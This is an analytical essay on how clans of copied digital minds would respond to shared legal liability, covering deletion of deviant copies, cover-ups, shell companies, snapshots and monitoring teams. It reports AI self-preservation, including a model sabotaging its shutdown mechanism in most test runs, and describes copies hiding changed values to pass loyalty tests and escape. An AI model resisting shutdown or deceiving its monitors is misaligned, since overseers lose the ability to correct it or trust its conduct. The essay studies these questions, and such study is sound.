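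It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for a language model. Fines deter people because people want what money buys. A model might act to avoid its own shutdown, as some did in the peer-preservation tests, without having a lasting interest that an enforcer could threaten. Researchers could still test whether a threat changes what models do by telling each of ten instances that all ten will be shut down if one cheats, planting a cheat among them, and counting how many report it. Repeating the test with ten different models, and again without the threat, would separate the effect of being copies from the effect of the penalty.

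## How a copy clan would treat a deviant copy under shared liability

Copies of one mind may predict each other's habits well, but monitoring each other still takes time and money. Deleting a risky copy and starting another from a saved state is a less expensive way for a clan to limit its liability. No such clan exists, so nobody has seen how one would respond to a collective sanction. A few writers have discussed who should answer for a copy's crimes and how copies might keep each other loyal, but not when liability would lead a clan to delete a member. Answering that question requires combining their ideas with the economics of expulsion.

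### Who should answer for a copy's crime

In a mailing list post, Corbin (2001) asked whom society should punish if one of several duplicates of a person does something evil. He thought punishment made sense, for now, only to deter wrongdoers or remove them. He would punish only the duplicate that committed the crime if it came from "lower level" impulses, but would consider punishing all the close duplicates if it came from beliefs or an ideology.

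The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Re: Forks, Duplicates, and Justice* (2001). He thought society clearly should not punish the other duplicates if the copies split so long ago that the original could not conceivably have anticipated the crime and prevented it. He left open whether society should punish them if the original could have prevented it.

Hanson's test applies the threat to the mind before it splits. Suppose a mind is about to divide into ten copies and send one to work for a firm with a history of fraud. There is a 10% chance that this copy will join in the fraud. If it does, the authorities will fine each of the ten copies 20. If the mind cares equally about all its future copies, it expects to lose 0.1 × 10 × 20 = 20, so it will give up as much as 20 to avoid the risk, perhaps by refusing the job. On this reading, which goes further than Hanson's few sentences, a collective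 sanction could prevent a crime even if the copies never watched each other.

The two tests lead to different results when all the copies inherited a violent temper. Corbin would punish only the copy that lost its temper. Under Hanson's test, the other copies might be liable too, because the original may have known about its temper and could have sought treatment before copying itself. Hanson added that the case for punishing the duplicates is stronger if they are easier to find than the offender. That reason rests on convenience, like the arrest of everyone in Pringle's car, and not on whether the duplicates could have prevented the crime.

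Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that the law holds people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two related AI instances could resemble each other more than a man of sixty resembles himself at twenty. They therefore suggest, very tentatively, that related instances may share some rights and responsibilities, for example over a reputation.

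Their comparison fits copies that split from the offender after the crime better than those that split before it. A copy made after the crime remembers committing it and can spend the proceeds, just as an older man can. If such copies were free of liability, an offender could duplicate itself and let one duplicate take the punishment. A copy made before the crime has neither the memory nor the proceeds, so an enforcer needs another reason to charge it, such as Hanson's.

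In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that sanctions should follow goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crime will not deter Betty. But suppose both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty stays free, or give Betty her own property before anyone can seize it. To deter these twins, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

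Corbin's distinction between impulses and beliefs comes close to this but does not cover an important case. Ten copies may all believe that getting rich justifies fraud, yet each may want the money only for itself. They would then compete with each other, and a fine on one would not bother the rest.

Bostrom and Shulman discuss the opposite case, in which minds would sacrifice themselves for a collective goal. Threats of personal punishment do not deter such minds, so the law might have to aim sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created the minds. In the earlier example, where an offence advances a shared cause by 100, fining each of ten copies 20 gave none of them a reason to interfere. But if the copies would otherwise have given that money to the cause, the fines take 200 from it, and every copy has a reason to prevent the offence. Deleting the offender would not work nearly as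 well, because the other nine would carry on.

Whoever sets the rules will also face political pressure. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. In its chapter *Rules*, he observes that courts exclude hearsay and statistical inferences about members of groups, partly to keep coalition politics out of their decisions. He expects em clans to form even more effective coalitions than families do, so em law may have to do more to keep such politics out. Lineage liability would make this harder, because each case would affect whole clans, and a large clan might get its rivals charged and itself excused.

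### Loyalty tests and scheduled deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how a clan might keep its members alike. It would save the state of one emulation, test copies of it for loyalty in staged situations, and examine their software directly. Copies of the approved state would then work for a limited time. The clan would delete them, with their consent, before experience could change their values, and replace them with fresh copies of the same state.

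Shulman wrote about the productivity and politics of copy clans, not their liability. A clan could run every task on a copy saved at its most alert, and copies with identical motives could keep agreements without a court to enforce them. Shared liability would give the clan another reason to delete copies on schedule, because each month of separate experience makes a copy's conduct harder to predict, and the whole clan would be liable for that copy's offences.

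Shulman gives several reasons why copies might agree to this. Those who think survival consists in psychological continuity might see deletion, followed by a restart from last night's copy, as no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. He cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned toward thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. He notes that the survey asked about a person's successor, not about a sibling copy that goes on living after the person is gone.

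Competition might also lead more clans to delete copies freely. Shulman expects that emulations in a competitive market would earn only enough to rent the hardware they run on. A clan that deleted copies freely would be more productive, so it could outbid the others for hardware.

Wages that low would also strengthen the case for collective sanctions, because a copy that earns just enough to keep running cannot pay a fine of 400.

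In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that clans would need such devotion. He thought it might take a lot of resources to detect and remove changes in values, which may not be easy to separate from the rest of a large mind. Property and contracts could serve much of the same purpose. A copy would agree before its creation that it starts life with certain resources and that its life ends when it can no longer afford to live. Copies need property rights against other clans anyway, so applying these rights within the clan should take little extra effort.

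Hanson was not writing about crime, but his arrangement would suit individual liability if each copy received a deposit when it split and forfeited it for an offence. The original would have to set aside 400 for each copy to cover the full sanction, so it would make fewer copies and think harder about where to send them.

Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company, the A-corp, that humans would own and AIs would run. Its AI managers would hold a secret digital key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100. Whatever an AI did with such a permission would count as the company's act, and the company could not defend itself by arguing that a subordinate had exceeded its authority. Victims could sue for the company's assets, which the managers would need for their own goals.

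Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to share full control only with AIs they are confident have the same goals. Managers who choose badly will lose the company's money, and over time the surviving companies will be those that act as coherent agents. A similar incentive made landlords screen tenants under nuisance ordinances. Unlike a landlord, an A-corp can also employ an AI it distrusts and give it very narrow permissions.

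### What deletion is worth to a clan

Suppose a copy has started to break small rules, and its figures match those of the risky member in the earlier example of expulsion. It is worth 10 a year. Monitoring costs 4 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an offence from 5% to 1%. The clan pays 400 for each offence, which equals the harm. A human group would keep and monitor such a member, because after paying 4 for monitoring and an expected 4 for offences (1% of 400), it would still gain 2 a year.

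The clan can instead delete the copy and restore an earlier state of it, which costs 1. If the copy became deviant after the clan saved that state, the restored copy carries a 1% risk without monitoring and nets 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 in its first year. If the copy inherited its deviance, the restored copy has the same fault and needs the same monitoring, so it nets 10 − 1 − 4 − 4 = 1. The clan therefore deletes a copy that became deviant through experience and keeps one that was deviant from the start.

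| What the clan does | Clan's gain in the first year | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the copy unwatched | −10 | 20 |
| Keeps and monitors it | 2 | 4 |
| Deletes and restores it (acquired deviance) | 5 | 4 |
| Deletes, restores and monitors it (inherited deviance) | 1 | 4 |
| Deletes it without a replacement | 0 | 0 |

A human group in this position expels a member only when the sanction is above 600. If the deviance is acquired, the clan prefers deleting the copy to leaving it unwatched once the sanction is above 25. Deletion and monitoring both leave a 1% risk, so the expected sanction is the same for either, and deletion always leaves the clan 3 better off. Changing the sanction therefore cannot lead the clan to monitor a copy that it could restore instead.

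Restoring an old state is risky if the clan doesn't know what caused the deviance. An unwatched replacement would bring the clan expected sanctions of 4 a year if the deviance was acquired and 20 if it was inherited. The clan does better to keep and monitor the deviant copy unless it is more than 81% sure that the deviance was acquired. Putting saved copies in the offender's situation would help the clan identify the cause.

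The clan may also be unsure whether a copy is deviant. Restoring a copy costs 1 and saves 16 a year if the copy was deviant, so the clan gains by deleting any copy with more than a one in sixteen chance of being deviant. Suppose ten copies in a thousand are deviant, and a loyalty test of the kind Shulman describes flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. The test flags 9 deviant copies and about 50 sound ones. Each flagged copy has about a 15% chance of being deviant, so the clan deletes all 59. An employer who had to find and train replacements would be much more careful about false alarms.

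Deleting a risky copy prevents it from offending again, while expelling a risky person can move his offences elsewhere. Counting only money, deletion also makes society better off, because the clan gains 3 and outsiders bear the same risk. Deletion is over-exclusion only if it sacrifices something worth more than 3, such as the evidence the copy held, what it had learned or its own interest in continuing.

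Narrower permissions might save the copy without changing the sanction. Suppose a copy that may give advice but not spend money is worth 8 a year and has a 0.5% risk without monitoring. The clan then nets 8 − 2 = 6, which is better than deletion, and outsiders bear half as much risk. This would not work for every job, since a copy that drives a truck is useless if it may only give advice.

### Deletion as a cover-up

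A clan may also delete a copy to hide its offence. As in the earlier cover-up example, suppose a group loses 100 if it reports an offence and 400 if the enforcer discovers that it hid one. If the enforcer has a 40% chance of discovery while the copy still exists, the clan loses 160 on average by hiding the offence, so it reports. If deletion cuts the chance to 10%, the clan can delete the copy, restore an earlier one and stay silent. Its expected loss is then 41, with 40 from possible discovery and 1 from replacing the copy.

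Where clans delete all their copies on schedule, an outsider would not find an offender's disappearance suspicious and could not easily tell it from routine deletion. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a similar problem. A swarm of AI instances tries to improve a family's internet connection and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI comes to the door three months later, some of the instances no longer exist.

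Bostrom and Shulman want developers to save the full state of the most advanced AI systems whenever an instance ends, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of an AI's budget on storage. They propose this for the AI's welfare, since people might later revive it, but the snapshot would also hold its memory of what it did. In *Rules*, Hanson suggests that archived minds from just before an event could be used in legal cases to show what an em knew and intended.

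He also suggests asking the close copies of an erased em what it would have wanted. Close copies would be less useful as witnesses to a crime, because a copy that split off before the crime would not remember it and, under shared liability, would be punished for answering truthfully.

A legal duty to keep snapshots can be inferred from these two proposals, and it would have to be enforced through inspections. Suppose the enforcer audits one deletion in five and fines the clan 500 if the snapshot is missing. Destroying the snapshot then raises the expected cost of the cover-up by 100, to 141. If the clan keeps a genuine snapshot, an audit will reveal the offence, so the total chance of discovery rises from 10% to 28% and the cover-up costs 113. Reporting the offence costs 100, which is less in both cases. The clan might still submit a snapshot with edited memories, so an outsider would have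 to hold the snapshots or at least a tamper-proof record of them.

Reading a whole mind would also expose everything private in it. Hanson imagines an isolated police copy that examines private data and then ends, revealing only that it found no violation. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector that discards its memories after reporting whether a crime is taking place. They suggest publishing its source code so everyone can check how it works. Ending the inspector or erasing its memories protects an innocent clan's privacy, but if the inspector overlooks something, nobody can ask it later what it saw.

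Under Shulman's scheme for policing treaties, rival clans would place joint monitoring teams inside each clan, and every team member could independently raise an alarm. The program running the team would allow only short, public messages, so that nobody could send secrets in code. The teams would regularly return to a saved state and forget what they had learned, so each clan could let the others' monitors in. Shulman had arms control in mind, but such a team could also watch for crimes. A monitor from a rival clan would not share in the punishment of the deviant copy's clan, so it would have no reason to hide an offence, though it might have a reason to invent one.

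### Disowning copies and setting up shells

A clan that can't hide an offence may claim that the copy had already left. Holding the group liable for anyone who was a member at the time solves this for people, but a copy may have no fixed address or employer to show where it belonged. In an A-corp, each action carries a digital signature that identifies the permission behind it, and investigators can trace that permission through the managers to the human owners. The company can revoke a copy's permission, but it cannot erase the signatures on the copy's past actions, and it remains liable even after deleting the copy.

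The system cannot trace a copy that acts without a permission, for example by hacking into a bank or hitting a pedestrian. Arbel and colleagues accept that markets won't solve this, because a pedestrian has no chance to check credentials. They want the law to require AIs that deal with the public to register through an A-corp, and to require businesses to verify the AIs' credentials.

Lineage liability could cover unregistered copies by holding the clan they came from responsible, which goes further than Arbel and colleagues propose. But this would also punish clans whose copies are stolen, since a thief could make a stolen copy commit crimes. Bostrom and Shulman compare pirating a digital mind to kidnapping. A rival might steal a copy to get the clan fined, much as insurgents attack from places they don't control so that the army's reprisals fall on their opponents. Hanson's test would excuse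 a clan that could not have prevented the theft, though the clan might have trouble proving that the copy was stolen.

A clan can also disown a copy before it does anything wrong. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability for A-corps, which means that victims can usually claim only what the company owns. Suppose the clan puts its risky copy in a separate company with assets of 50 and doesn't monitor the copy. The clan nets 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5, more than from any other choice, and outsiders bear the full 20 of expected harm.

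Arbel and colleagues think registration fees and capital requirements would discourage clans from creating a company for every instance. They add that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital. In the example, if the clan could earn 6 by restricting the copy instead, a fee above 1.5 a year would make the separate company unprofitable by comparison. A rule that every company must hold more than 80 would do the same, because 10 − 0.05 × 80 = 6. Both amounts are much smaller than the 400 of harm, so regulators could discourage shells without requiring full cover for every copy. The calculation assumes that a restricted copy is still useful. If deletion and monitoring were the only alternatives, the capital requirement would have to exceed 100.

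### The cost of staying the same

Hanson's main objection to Shulman's plan is that it would slow innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. If a clan keeps returning to a single state, its copies would be good on average but may be much worse at each job than a copy that had specialized in it.

Liability can make this worse. Suppose a copy's value rises by 2 a year with experience, while its yearly chance of an offence rises by half a percentage point a year as it diverges. At a sanction of 400, the clan's expected liability also rises by 2 a year, which cancels the gain from experience. Restoring the copy's old state would cost 1 and gain nothing, so the clan lets it go on learning. At a sanction of 1,600, expected liability rises by 8 a year, and the clan does best to restore the copy about every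 seven months. If an offence does 400 of harm, the larger sanction over-deters, because the clan discards experience that was worth the risk, though outsiders would see only its very good record.

Hanson had products and skills in mind, but the clan also loses the independent judgment that copies gain as they diverge. It will even delete copies that were right to dissent. If all the other copies followed a harmful rule, a copy that broke it would look deviant, and the next restoration would erase whatever had changed its mind.

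Archiving deviant copies instead of erasing them would preserve their knowledge, but someone would have to run a copy again to use what it knew. The clan would be liable for whatever that copy did, so it would probably not use the archive unless the enforcer let it consult archived copies under restricted permissions, with a lower sanction for their violations.

### What the deleted copy loses

Bostrom and Shulman believe that accurate brain emulations would be conscious, and that current AI training includes "frequent killing and replacement", which would be extremely unethical if done to humans. Deleting one copy and starting another need not reduce the total amount of conscious experience, and under the idea of survival that made Shulman's copies willing to die, the loss would be small just after a split. The loss grows as the copy gains memories, plans and friends that no other copy has.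 A clan that fears liability has most reason to delete copies that have changed a great deal, and these may often be the ones with the most to lose.

In the example, the clan gains only 3 from deletion, so even a small value on the copy's continued life would make deletion the wrong choice for society. The sanction does not make the clan count this loss, but a fee of more than 3 per deletion would. The fee would also discourage deletions that the copies themselves wanted.

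Consent only partly answers the objection. Bostrom and Shulman warn that it can't reliably protect AIs if their creators have engineered it, or if one unusually compliant mind copies itself into a large exploited class. The consent also comes from the mind before the split, or from a copy that has only just begun to diverge. The clan wants to delete the copy because its values have changed, and with those new values it may no longer agree.

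Such a copy has a motive to hide its doubts, pass the loyalty tests and escape. Arbel and colleagues report an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when they were told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies' survival partly as if it were their own. If copied minds were similar, a promise to keep a snapshot of the deviant copy and perhaps revive it might reduce its motive to escape.

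The snapshot would have to contain what the copy cares about. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because they might resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this won't reassure an AI that identifies with its own conversation or memories instead of the weights. Similarly, a clan's promise to keep only the original state wouldn't reassure a copy that had lived apart for years.

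### Credit for reporting

A discount for reporting an offence and surrendering the copy would discourage cover-ups, but it can't cover the whole penalty. If a clan could settle its liability by surrendering the deviant copy, as a Roman master could surrender a slave, it would lose only the 1 it costs to restore another. Monitoring would then save it 0.04 a year and cost 4, so the clan would leave its copies unmonitored and hand over offenders as they appeared.

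If a clan gives up copies easily, its evidence also becomes less reliable. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to reprogram digital minds directly. A clan with that ability could protect a valuable offender by giving another copy false memories of the crime and handing that copy over. The scapegoat would confess sincerely and might pass any lie detector. Anna's false confessions had the same purpose, but she knew she was lying.

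The enforcer should therefore give credit for records that outsiders can check, such as signed actions and snapshots from before the offence, and only a little for the confession. The penalty for a reported offence must also stay high enough after the discount to motivate precautions and monitoring. In the example, the clan has no reason to take any precaution unless it loses more than 25 from an offence, and no reason to monitor unless it loses more than 100. These figures and the scapegoat problem are inferences, and none of the writers on copies discusses them.

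### Liability that fades after the split

Hanson's foreseeability test implies that copies should become less liable for each other as time passes, though he did not propose a schedule. Suppose the clan pays the full 400 for an offence just after a split, and the amount falls evenly to zero over five years. If the clan can't usefully restore a copy, it will monitor that copy until the penalty falls to 100, three years and nine months after the split. After that it stops watching, and outsiders bear 20 a year in expected harm unless someone else is responsible. The copy's own deposit could fill this gap if it were large enough.

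A rule that reduced shared liability with the time since copies split would protect copies from punishment for the crimes of near strangers, and would give the clan less reason to delete those that had lived apart longest. A clan could abuse the rule by restoring a six-year-old snapshot and claiming that it was no longer liable for the copy's crimes because the copy had split off six years ago. To prevent this, the enforcer could start the clock when the copy begins to run, since the clan chose to run it and could have tested it first.

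Calendar time is a poor measure of divergence because digital minds can run at different speeds. A copy that runs a hundred times faster than its sibling lives through five years of experience in less than three weeks. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so an enforcer could count the time the copy has experienced instead. A clan could then shorten its liability by running a risky copy very fast, but the copy would also diverge faster, and the clan would have to pay for the hardware.

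Even experienced time is only a rough guide to how much a copy has changed. One copy might hardly change in ten years at the same dull job, while another might join a cult within a month. An enforcer with a snapshot of the mind from the split could instead rerun it in the offender's situation. If the rerun copies often offend, the original could probably have foreseen the risk. This would test Hanson's condition directly, but each run would create another conscious mind and lead it toward a crime, and the enforcer would then have to decide what to do with it.
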